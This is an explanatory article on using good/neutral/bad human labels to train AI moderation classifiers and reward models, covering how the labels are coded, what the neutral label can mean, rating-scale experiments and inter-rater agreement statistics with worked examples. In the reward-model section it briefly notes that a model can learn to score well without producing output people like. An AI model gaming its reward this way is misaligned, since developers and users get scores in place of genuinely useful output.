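# Three-Level Human Feedback Labels (Good, Neutral, Bad) for Training AI Moderation: Uses, Reliability and Failures as a Reward

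## What three-level labels are and how they train a moderation model

A three-level label is one person's judgement of one item on an ordered scale with three values, such as good, neutral and bad. Companies and researchers collect these labels from raters, such as paid annotators, moderators or ordinary users, and use them to train software that decides which content is acceptable. The scale is quick to use and easy to explain, but it leaves much unspecified, so whoever sets up the training has to make assumptions.

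Three moderators might give three different labels to this comment under a news article about a new bypass: "Only an idiot would vote for this, but you go ahead." One labels it good because heated talk about politics is normal on the site. Another labels it neutral because she cannot tell whether "idiot" refers to another commenter. The third labels it bad because the site's rules forbid insults. An engineer converts the labels to numbers, 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad, and averages them. The result is 0, the same score the comment would get if all three moderators had chosen neutral, so a model trained on the average cannot distinguish the two cases. A majority vote would not help either, since no label has a majority.

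### Two kinds of moderation

AI moderation covers two jobs. The older one is judging what people post on a platform. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) traces this job from keyword filters to classifiers, which are models that learn from human-labelled examples to sort items into categories. On large platforms, a classifier often scores posts first, and the score determines whether the platform acts on a post automatically or passes it to a human reviewer.

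The newer job, done by guard models, is judging what people ask a language model and what it answers. Qwen3Guard, from the open language model developer Qwen (2025), labels prompts and responses as safe, controversial or unsafe. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that classifiers designed to work alongside a chatbot may not suit the moderation of user posts. Datasets also differ on whether a borderline prompt should pass, since the model's answer may still be harmless.

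### Order without distance

The labels good, neutral and bad form an ordinal scale, which puts values in order without fixing how far apart they are. Neutral lies between the other two, but not necessarily halfway. A nominal scale only names categories, such as spam, harassment and self-harm. An interval scale has equal steps, like degrees Celsius, so differences and averages make sense.

Coding good, neutral and bad as 1, 0 and −1 puts neutral halfway between the other two. Coding them as 1, 0.5 and 0 does the same, with a different zero and unit. Suppose comment A receives three neutral labels, while comment B receives two good and one bad. B has the higher average on either coding (0.33 against 0, or 0.67 against 0.5). But if bad is coded as −3, with good and neutral still at 1 and 0, B's average drops to −0.33, below A's. All three codings keep the labels in the same order, so we can't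 tell from the labels alone which comment is better. That depends on how bad "bad" is, which the person who picks the numbers decides, often without noticing.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and its unit Jigsaw analyzed toxicity ratings both as evenly spaced numbers and as ordered categories. An outside company recruited US raters for three pools: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. Each of 25,500 news comments received 15 ratings. Raters scored insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, and toxicity on a four-point scale of −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (unsure) and 1 (not toxic). The average toxicity scores of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments. Averaging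 treats the step from "not toxic" to "unsure" as equal to the step from "toxic" to "very toxic". For significance tests, the researchers used ordinal logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a rating falls on the more toxic side of each boundary and doesn't require equal steps. In that analysis, the control pool was slightly less likely than the LGBTQ pool to rate comments as toxic (odds ratio 0.957), and did not differ significantly from the African American pool.

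It is also possible to estimate the distances. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) does this for ten ordinal questions about each comment, with a model of the form

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that a rater picks value k rather than the value just below it. θ is the comment's hate speech score, δ the difficulty of the question, α the severity of the rater, and τ_k the threshold for the step up to k. The thresholds are estimated from the data, so the steps can be unequal. The model also accounts for rater severity, so a comment does not score worse merely because it drew strict raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same family of models to AI raters and uses the order of the thresholds to check the scale. If the two thresholds of a three-level scale come out in the wrong order, the middle label is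 never the most likely choice at any level of severity, which means raters are not using it as a step between the other two.

### Labelling one item or comparing two

Raters can also compare two items and say which is better, instead of rating each one on a scale. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues find that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores. Reducing an output to one number can be hard and ill-defined, and the number may not separate outputs of similar quality. Jigsaw used comparisons in a public moderation competition, in which raters picked the more toxic of two comments.

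A moderator needs a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable speech as well as a ranking. Comparisons alone can't provide that cut-off, because the milder of two threats is still a threat, so somebody also has to judge single items. Three-level labels provide the cut-off but don't rank items that share a label. If raters sort 300 comments into three equal groups, the labels hold no information about the order within each group of 100.

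### Three uses of a label

Raters may label the content, or they may label the AI moderator's decision about it as good, middling or bad. A model can be trained on either kind of label in three ways.

A classifier can be trained to predict the rater's label. For each item, it outputs three probabilities that add up to one. Training lowers a loss, commonly −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's label. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at p = 0.1 it is 2.3. When trained on all three labels for the bypass comment, the classifier reaches its lowest loss by giving each label a probability of one third, which preserves the split among raters. This loss doesn't assign numbers to the labels or use their order. When the label is bad, the loss is the same whether the misplaced probability is on good or neutral. The distances between labels begin to matter when an engineer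 assigns them numbers, either to combine the three probabilities into one severity score or to average the labels before training the model to predict that average.

People cannot rate every output of a model in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an output. With numerical labels, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the human rating, so it depends on the distances between the numbers assigned to the labels. If good, neutral and bad are 1, 0 and −1, predicting neutral for a bad output gives a loss of 1, and predicting good gives a loss of 4. Training on comparisons does not depend on these distances. It raises σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected output, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. An engineer can convert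 three-level labels into such pairs, good over neutral and neutral over bad, and drop pairs with the same label.

Developers then train the model they want to improve to earn high scores from the reward model. Fernandes and colleagues stress that these scores are an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. A model can learn to score well without producing output that people like, so developers usually subtract a penalty from its score for drifting too far from its original version.

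Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number called the reward, and **the label can serve directly as that reward**. The model produces an output, a rater labels it, and the algorithm changes the odds of similar outputs. In REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, each update is h(x, y) ∇log p(y | x), where h is the label's number and ∇log p(y | x) is the direction that makes output y likelier for input x. A label of 1 makes the output likelier, −1 makes it less likely, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. If the labels are 1, 0.5 and 0 instead, a neutral output gets half the update of a good one, and a bad output gets none. Over many samples this difference averages out, because a constant added to every reward cancels on average.

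Spacing does not wash out. Compare a model that always earns neutral with one that earns good half the time and bad the other half:

| Numbers for good, neutral, bad | Average reward, always neutral | Average reward, half good and half bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With equal spacing, training favours neither playing safe nor the gamble. It favours playing safe if neutral counts as good, and the gamble if neutral counts as bad. In one experiment, Qwen used the coding in the bottom row, giving a reward of 1.0 when Qwen3Guard classed a response and the reasoning behind it as safe, and 0.0 for controversial or unsafe. The labels came from a guard model instead of a person, but the arithmetic is the same. OpenAI faced a similar choice about how to count the neutral labels in PRM800K, its dataset of graded steps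 in mathematical solutions.

In a cruder direct method, developers keep only the outputs that people labelled good and train the model to imitate them. They don't have to turn the labels into numbers, but they lose whatever the model could have learned from the neutral and bad ones.

### What the middle label can mean

Each of these codings treats the middle label as a single thing. Raters use it for at least four.

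A neutral label can mean middling quality, as when a comment is a bit rude or a moderator's decision was passable. This is the only meaning for which a value between good and bad is an obvious choice.

The middle label can also mean that the rater is unsure, as 0 does on the toxicity scale of Goyal and colleagues. A rater may be unsure for unrelated reasons. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, separate ambiguity, where the instructions are too thin to determine a label, from impossibility, where the item itself lacks the information. Better instructions resolve ambiguity, but a moderator who cannot tell whom "idiot" refers to needs to see the rest of the thread. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) puts "can't solve" in a separate category from cases where raters waver between the substantive answers.

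The middle label can also mean that the answer depends on the moderation rules. Qwen's "controversial" label roughly covers content whose harmfulness varies with context or is disputed across applications. Specifying the rules can resolve such cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their classifier on identical posts with opposite labels, each paired with the written rules that produced it. One set of hate speech rules might ban microaggressions and another only violent threats against certain groups, but a given post should have a definite answer under either set.

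Finally, a neutral label may mean that nobody reacted. A system that stores thumbs-up as 1 and thumbs-down as −1 can easily store silence as 0. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that some human trainers reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others mostly punish. Silence therefore means disapproval from a trainer who only rewards and approval from one who only punishes. Experimenters have also changed what silence meant by changing the instructions.

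When the neutral label covers all of these cases, a model has to learn one response to items that have little in common. The clearest evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *DynaSent* (2020), a benchmark for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral, reports that models did far worse on the neutral class than on the others in older datasets, but not in its own. When new raters relabelled part of one older dataset, they mostly kept the positive and negative labels, but they labelled much of the neutral class as mixed or reached no majority. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) studies judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. In that task, "neutral" covers both pairs that raters agree are neutral and pairs that raters disagree about, and models told the classes apart better once these two kinds of pairs had separate labels.

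Some moderation datasets go further and count doubt as approval. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) uses two labels and counts "unsure" as "not toxic", so a comment that a rater could not judge becomes a training example of acceptable speech. *Before the Labels* (2026) warns of the same loss in clinical notes on suicide attempts, where merging "unsure" with "negative" records a clinician's uncertainty as a no. Adding a separate "can't tell" button and leaving the label blank when a rater gives no answer would prevent most of this with little extra work.

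### Reliability and validity

Even if the middle label is well defined, the labels may not measure the right thing. Harvey and colleagues call a measurement reliable if it repeats and valid if it is correct. Agreement between raters is evidence only of reliability. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the habits of the rater and passing lapses such as fatigue. Adding raters averages out lapses and individual habits, but it doesn't remove an error that the item causes every rater to make, so raters can agree on a wrong label.

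For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues asked workers whether tweets could offend anyone, with the answers no, maybe and yes. Any two workers gave the same answer 76% of the time, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. When the researchers told workers that tweets were probably in African American English, the share of "yes" answers for the same tweets fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Some of the original labels had reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect, and three quarters of the workers described themselves as White. Classifiers trained on two widely used datasets with the same bias were about twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English.

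AI raters can be highly consistent and still wrong. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label the same news comments twice, and only 2.4% of its toxicity flags changed. Among comments that human raters had called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

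## Why three levels: experiments on the length of rating scales

Moderation doesn't require three labels. Raters could sort comments into two groups or score them from 0 to 100. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) draws on four datasets of graded labels for tweets, comments and discussion posts, of which one has four levels and the others have five. People who choose three levels give up detail to make labelling easier, and survey researchers have argued for about a century over how much detail is lost.

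### The practical case for a short scale

A scale with n levels has n − 1 boundaries, and each boundary needs a rule and some examples. Instructions for a three-level scale have to explain two boundaries, one between good and neutral and one between neutral and bad. With seven levels, raters must learn six, and more comments lie close to a boundary, where two careful raters can easily disagree.

Three levels can also match what a platform does with a post, which is often to leave it up, send it to a reviewer or remove it. If the platform removes everything "very bad" and everything "extremely bad", separating the two is wasted effort for the rater. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers who combine verdicts from several fact-checking sites tend to merge them into a few levels, perhaps because the public finds those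 easier to interpret. Frary (2002), quoted by the user-research firm MeasuringU, argues that on most scales much of the variation in scores comes from whether people answer favourably or unfavourably, and that a short scale captures this.

The third level also gives raters a label for doubtful items. With only two labels, a rater who can't decide has to guess, and nobody can later tell the guess from a confident answer. But a short scale pushes some people who do have an opinion into the middle. Sauro's *Is a Three-Point Scale Good Enough?* describes a 1939 experiment in which Ghiselli had 200 students judge the sincerity of advertising for 41 brands. Half could answer yes or no, and half had four grades from "very sincere" to "very insincere". Everyone could also answer "uncertain", and fewer students did so when they had the four grades. Yes, uncertain and no make a three-level scale, so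 some of its "uncertain" answers were probably mild opinions that had no label of their own.

### Two experiments with different answers

The best-known defence of short scales comes from Matell and Jacoby (1971). They gave 360 psychology students a 60-item questionnaire about values. Each student answered one of 18 versions, which differed only in the number of points on the scale, from 2 to 19, and answered it again three weeks later. Reliability and validity hardly changed with the number of points, and Matell and Jacoby concluded that two or three could be enough. They also thought that researchers could collapse answers from longer scales into two or three levels without losing reliability or validity.

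However, only about 20 students answered each version, so the correlations are imprecise. For example, if two versions had test-retest correlations of 0.86 and 0.94, the difference would not be statistically significant by the standard test for comparing correlations (z = 1.3, where significance requires 1.96). A steady trend across all 18 versions would have been easier to detect, but the experiment could have missed a real weakness in the three-point version.

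Those two correlations, for three points and for eight or nine, come from *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000). Its 149 respondents, mostly students, each chose a shop or restaurant they had visited and gave it an overall score out of 100. They then rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness, on eleven scales, one for each length from 2 to 11 points and one with 101 points. Each respondent got the scales in a different random order, and 129 respondents repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later.

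Preston and Colman measured discriminating power by comparing the third of respondents who gave the highest overall scores with the third who gave the lowest. A larger t statistic means the ratings separated the two groups more clearly. Respondents also scored each scale from 0 to 100 on how easy it was to use, how quick it was to use and how well it let them express their feelings.

| Points on the scale | Test-retest reliability | Discriminating power (t) | Easy to use | Quick to use | Expresses feelings |
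|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

The three-point scale had the lowest reliability and discriminating power, slightly below even the two-point scale, though some of these gaps may be due to chance. It was significantly less reliable than every scale from 6 to 11 points, but not than those with 2, 4, 5 or 101. Only the 9-point and 101-point scales had significantly better discriminating power. Three-point ratings also correlated least with the overall score, at 0.82 against 0.89 for nine points, but no differences on that measure were significant.

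These figures only weakly support the practical case. Respondents rated three-point scales as quicker than five-point scales, but by less than two points out of 100, and they found five-point scales easier. These ratings are also impressions, since Preston and Colman did not time anyone. They advise using three or five points when respondents are under time pressure, and seven, nine or ten otherwise.

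### Many coarse answers or one

The two experiments differ in how many answers went into each score. Matell and Jacoby's questionnaire had 60 items, while Preston and Colman's respondents rated five aspects of service on each scale. The number of answers matters because a coarse scale rounds each answer, and averaging many answers reduces the rounding error.

If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a scale with n points divides that range into n equal bands and rounds each opinion to the middle of its band, the standard deviation of the rounding error is 1/(n√12). This is 0.096 for three points and 0.041 for seven. Averaging k answers with unrelated rounding errors divides it by √k, so the average of five or six answers on a three-point scale has about the same rounding error as a single answer on a seven-point scale. With 60 answers on the three-point scale, it falls to 0.012.

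Lehmann and Hulbert (1972), in *Are Three-Point Scales Always Good Enough?*, reached much the same view with a computer simulation. According to Sauro, they found two or three points adequate when a researcher averages over people and many items, but recommended at least five or six when the individual scale matters. Even with 30 items added together, moving from three points to six or seven cut the error roughly in half. The rounding formula gives a similar ratio however many answers are averaged. But with many items the error is already small, so halving it gains little.

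Real questionnaires mostly fit this pattern. Sauro mentions a 50-item software questionnaire that works with agree, undecided and disagree. Lewis randomly assigned 242 people to versions of UMUX-Lite, a very short usability questionnaire. The 5-, 7- and 11-point versions performed about equally well, but the 3-point version had unacceptable internal consistency (0.61, where 1 is perfect), meaning that answers to related questions did not agree well enough.

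Researchers still disagree about how far extra items can make up for having fewer levels. Green and Rao (1970) found in a simulation that extra items could not make up for them. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, a 2008 simulation with 30 items, found that four to seven levels worked best. In *Does the number of response options matter?*, 1,358 students took a personality test with 2 to 11 options or a sliding scale. Scales with two to five options were less precise, but the test's relation to outside criteria did not follow the same pattern.

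A moderation label is usually about a single comment, so it can be averaged only across raters. That helps less than averaging across questions, because raters who see a comment the same way also round it the same way. If 15 people all find a comment slightly rude and choose neutral, the average is neutral and doesn't show the slight rudeness. Averaging recovers that detail only when judgements fall on both sides of the boundary between two labels, so that a somewhat worse comment gets a few more bad labels. Goyal and colleagues had 15 ratings per comment, but with only one label there is nothing to average, and Lehmann and Hulbert recommended five or six points for that case.

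### The most that one label can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a label can convey. If a share pᵢ of all items receives label i, the average information per label is at most

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with both answers equally likely. Three labels that raters use equally often carry at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for two labels and 2.81 for seven.

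On most platforms, however, the large majority of posts are acceptable. If 80% of labels are good, 15% neutral and 5% bad, the most information a label can carry on average falls to 0.88 bits, less than the 1 bit from a fair coin flip. Merging neutral and bad would leave 0.72 bits, so the third label adds only 0.16 bits per item on average. It may still be worth having, because the formula weights each distinction by how often it comes up, and a platform may care far more about the rare distinction between a rude comment and a threat.

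Rating errors lower the figure further. Suppose the three labels are equally common, and raters give the correct one 80% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. Then 0.92 of the 1.58 bits are noise, and the label conveys 0.66 bits about the comment. Adding levels raises the maximum number of bits a label can carry, but it adds information only if raters can tell the new levels apart.

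### Judging other people's words

Survey respondents report their own attitudes, while moderators apply somebody else's rules. Two customers can rate the same restaurant differently and both be right, but if two moderators give the same post different labels under the same rules, at least one has made a mistake or the rules are unclear. Test-retest reliability does not detect such conflicts, because it compares each person's ratings only with their own earlier ones. It also matters little whether a scale lets moderators express their feelings. Preston and Colman's respondents chose among numbers with only the two ends named, whereas moderation labels usually have definitions. Preston and Colman warn against generalising beyond similar respondents and scales.

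Their review of earlier work does cover agreement between raters, where the evidence is mixed. Bendig (1954) found roughly constant agreement with three, five, seven and nine levels, and less with eleven. A later simulation found that agreement rose up to seven levels and barely changed after that.

Roitero and colleagues came closer to moderation by having people judge statements against an outside standard. They hired US crowd workers to assess 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, which professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Each worker used only one scale, with 3, 6 or 101 levels. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale, and had to find a web page to support each judgement.

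The choice of scale did not affect the quality of the judgements. Agreement among the workers was low, but their combined answers tracked the experts' well once the researchers had merged some levels. So when answers from untrained workers are pooled in groups of ten, using three levels seems to reduce quality very little. The experiment does not show whether this holds for trained moderators, or when each item gets only one label.

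*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that workers using the longest scale, which had 101 levels, also failed the task more often and completed it less often. Each worker also judged two planted statements, one obviously true and one obviously false. Workers chose the extreme value for these less often as the number of levels increased, so scores on the long scale varied even when the right answer was obvious.

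### Scale length in AI training and evaluation

In AI training, the clearest evidence for a third level comes from comparisons between two answers, where the middle label means a tie. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models on labels with two, three or five levels. They simulated the labels instead of collecting them from people. They used a larger reward model to estimate the probability that one answer was better than the other, then drew labels at random so that the average label matched that probability.

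If the probability is 0.8, for example, a two-level label equals 1 in 80% of draws and 0 in the rest. A three-level label equals 1 in 60% of draws and 0.5 in the other 40%. Both average 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so the reward model learns from less noisy data. The table shows how often the trained models picked the better answer on a test set unlike their training data.

| Labels used in training | Llama model | Gemma model |
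|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the third level, and going from three to five added less than one percentage point. On test data similar to the training data, the number of levels made almost no difference. The simulation assumes that the middle label appears exactly as often as the probabilities require. Human raters who also choose neutral when they are confused or in a hurry would break that assumption, and the gain might shrink or disappear.

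Two experiments from 2026 vary the scales that language models use to grade text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and model scores was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, where 1 is perfect. All raters could give fractions, such as 3.5 on the 0–5 scale, so the experiment tests the range of numbers and doesn't show how many levels to use.

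*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the number of levels but did not include a three-level scale. Ten models rated the toxicity of 521 sentences and the sentiment of 501 others on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 in decimals, and 0 to 100. The paper converted these ratings to the 1–7 range and compared them with average human ratings from 1 to 7. Ratings on the two finer scales differed from the human averages by 0.44 points per sentence, and ratings on the two seven-level scales by 0.55.

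The numbering probably accounts for part of that gap. The scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 both have seven levels, yet models using the second rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the models treated zero as "neutral". A harmless sentence is neutral in the everyday sense, but zero on this scale means halfway to extremely toxic, equivalent to 4 out of 7. The error shrank when the prompt explained what each value meant. Labeling toxicity as good, neutral or bad carries the same risk, because a rater may label an ordinary, harmless comment neutral when the scale's designer meant it to be labeled good.

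## How agreement between raters is measured

If two raters understand the Neutral label differently, they will label some of the same comments differently. In the invented example below, raters A and B labelled the same 100 comments. Each cell gives the number of comments that received that pair of labels.

| | B: good | B: neutral | B: bad | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 60 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
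| A: neutral | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| A: bad | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Total for B | 67 | 19 | 14 | 100 |

The raters chose the same label for the 76 comments on the diagonal. They were one level apart on 21 comments and at opposite ends of the scale on 3. Common agreement statistics range from 0.50 to 0.76 for this table, although all of them equal 1 when raters agree perfectly.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

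Percent agreement, written p_o, is the share of comments to which both raters gave the same label. In the example it is (60 + 8 + 8)/100 = 0.76. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, calls it a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when some labels are much more common than others. In the example, A labels 70% of the comments good and B labels 67% good. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would still choose "good" for about 47% of the comments.

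Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each label and adding up the results gives the agreement expected by chance:

p_e = 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.19 + 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.52

Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the raters filled:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) = (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.50

The raters would agree on 52 comments by chance alone, and they agreed on 24 of the remaining 48. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

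The 52% is the agreement we would expect if someone shuffled B's labels at random among the comments. Menzner and Leidner (2026) stress in *Multi-Label Agreement* that any such baseline depends on a model of how raters would label without real agreement, and different models give different baselines.

A coefficient called Scott's pi instead pools the two raters' frequencies before squaring and adding them. In the example this changes almost nothing, because A uses each label about as often as B does. The difference is larger when one rater is stricter. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the diagnoses of two neurologists who sorted 149 patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. One neurologist called 56% of the cases certain and the other 30%, and they agreed on 43% of the patients. Cohen's formula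 gives 0.21 for these data and Scott's gives 0.18. Cohen's result is higher because it uses each neurologist's own frequencies to calculate chance agreement, which gives a lower figure than pooling them.

### Giving partial credit for near misses

Kappa treats a good/neutral conflict and a good/bad conflict as equally serious. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added weights so that some disagreements could count for more than others. The calculation compares the weighted disagreement that the raters produced with the weighted disagreement expected by chance:

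κ_w = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement)/(weighted expected disagreement)

The weights are commonly linear or quadratic. Linear weights grow in proportion to the number of levels between two labels, and quadratic weights grow with the square of that number. On a three-level scale, a disagreement between neighbouring labels therefore counts half as much as one between good and bad under linear weights, and a quarter as much under quadratic weights.

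| Conflict | Observed | Expected by chance | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good/neutral | 14 | 25.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neutral/bad | 7 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Good/bad | 3 | 17.8 | 1 | 1 |

With linear weights, the observed disagreement is (21 × 0.5 + 3)/100 = 0.135 and the expected disagreement is 0.329, so weighted kappa is 0.59. With quadratic weights, the two figures are 0.0825 and 0.254, and weighted kappa is 0.67.

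Both exceed the unweighted 0.50 because the raters' disagreements were mostly mild. Good/bad disagreements made up 37% of those expected by chance but only 3 of the 24 that occurred. If they had made up more than 37% of the actual disagreements, weighting would have lowered the score. The table also contains more neutral/bad disagreements than chance would produce. A and B often noticed the same problem comments but disagreed about how bad they were.

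Both sets of weights put neutral halfway between good and bad, the same assumption an engineer makes when coding the labels as 1, 0 and −1. A platform that considers it worse to confuse a rude comment with a threat than with a harmless comment might instead use 0.25 for good/neutral, 0.75 for neutral/bad and 1 for good/bad, which gives 0.58. Because the weights affect the result, researchers should choose them before seeing the labels.

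### Krippendorff's alpha and distances that depend on the data

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement: α = 1 − D_o/D_e. It works for any number of raters and several kinds of scale. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) starts from a coincidence matrix, which counts every comment twice, once as an A–B pair and once as a B–A pair. The example then has 200 labels, and the result doesn't depend on which rater gave which label.

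| | Good | Neutral | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 120 | 14 | 3 | 137 |
| Neutral | 14 | 16 | 7 | 37 |
| Bad | 3 | 7 | 16 | 26 |

The ordinal version of alpha doesn't assume equal steps. Imagine lining up all 200 labels from good to bad. The 137 good labels take positions 1 to 137, with an average position of 69. The neutral labels average 156 and the bad ones 187.5. The distance between two labels is the gap between their average positions:

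- good to neutral: 156 − 69 = 87
- neutral to bad: 187.5 − 156 = 31.5
- good to bad: 187.5 − 69 = 118.5

Krippendorff's formula for the same distance adds the frequencies of the two labels and any labels between them, then subtracts half the combined frequency of the two labels. For good and bad, the distance is 200 − (137 + 26)/2 = 118.5.

The formula then squares the distances and multiplies each one by the number of conflicts. The observed conflicts add up to

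14 × 87² + 7 × 31.5² + 3 × 118.5² = 155,038.5

For the expected conflicts, the products of the label totals take the place of the counts:

137 × 37 × 87² + 37 × 26 × 31.5² + 137 × 26 × 118.5² = 89,340,300

With n = 200 labels, α = 1 − (n − 1) × 155,038.5/89,340,300 = 0.65.

After squaring, a good/neutral conflict counts 7.6 times as much as a neutral/bad one. Good is the most common label, and the distance between two labels depends on how many ratings lie between them, not on what the labels mean. This is odd for moderation, where confusing a borderline comment with a threat is usually the more serious mistake.

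The distances also change with the sample. Suppose a team picks comments that users have reported, and its raters produce 50 good, 80 neutral and 70 bad labels. The good/neutral distance is then 65 and the neutral/bad distance 75, so neutral/bad is now the wider gap. Two teams with the same rules could get different ordinal alphas partly because the label counts in their samples gave the same disagreements different weights.

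Alpha also has an interval version, which assumes equal steps between labels and gives 0.68 for the example, and a nominal version, which ignores their order and gives 0.50. In Krippendorff's illustration, the same data yield 0.743 as nominal, 0.815 as ordinal and 0.849 as interval. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper means by "Krippendorff's alpha".

### Gwet's AC1 and a different idea of chance

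In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that raters know the right label for some items and guess on the rest, with every label equally likely to be guessed. Two raters can therefore agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guessed. With three labels, they agree by chance on a third of those items.

How often they guessed is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread. If πₖ is the average of the two raters' frequencies for label k, the spread is Σπₖ(1 − πₖ). It is zero when every item gets the same label and reaches its maximum, 2/3 for three labels, when all labels are equally common. In the example the averages are 0.685, 0.185 and 0.13, and the spread is 0.480, or 72% of the maximum. A third of 72% is 0.24, which is the chance agreement in Gwet's coefficient, AC1. The same number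 comes from the general formula for q labels:

p_e = Σπₖ(1 − πₖ)/(q − 1) = 0.480/2 = 0.24

AC1 = (0.76 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.68

A weighted form, AC2, gives partial credit when raters choose nearby labels. *PrivDev* (2026), which maps types of personal data found in program code to a standard vocabulary, uses AC2 with quadratic weights. With those weights, AC2 is 0.84 on the example table.

### Why one table gives six numbers

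Every chance-corrected coefficient derived so far equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The coefficients use different rules for counting disagreements and different estimates of how much disagreement would occur by chance.

| Measure | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.24 | (no correction) | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
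| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.135 | 0.329 | 0.59 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.083 | 0.254 | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.110 | 0.320 | 0.65 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

(For alpha, the squared distances are scaled so that a good/bad conflict counts as 1.)

AC1 and quadratic kappa are almost equal here, but for different reasons. Quadratic kappa is higher than plain kappa because it gives partial credit when raters choose adjacent labels. AC1 gives no partial credit and is higher only because its estimate of chance agreement is so low. The two could differ widely on another table of ratings, so a paper can't use one to support the other.

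### When nearly everything is good

On most platforms the good label is far more common than in the example, and kappa can then be low even when raters agree on almost everything. Gwet gives an example in which two raters judged whether each of 125 people had some trait. Both said yes for 118 people and they disagreed on the other 7. That is 94.4% agreement, yet Scott's pi is −0.03 and Cohen's kappa is −0.02. Researchers call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that, for judgements with two possible labels, the paradox becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60% of the items.

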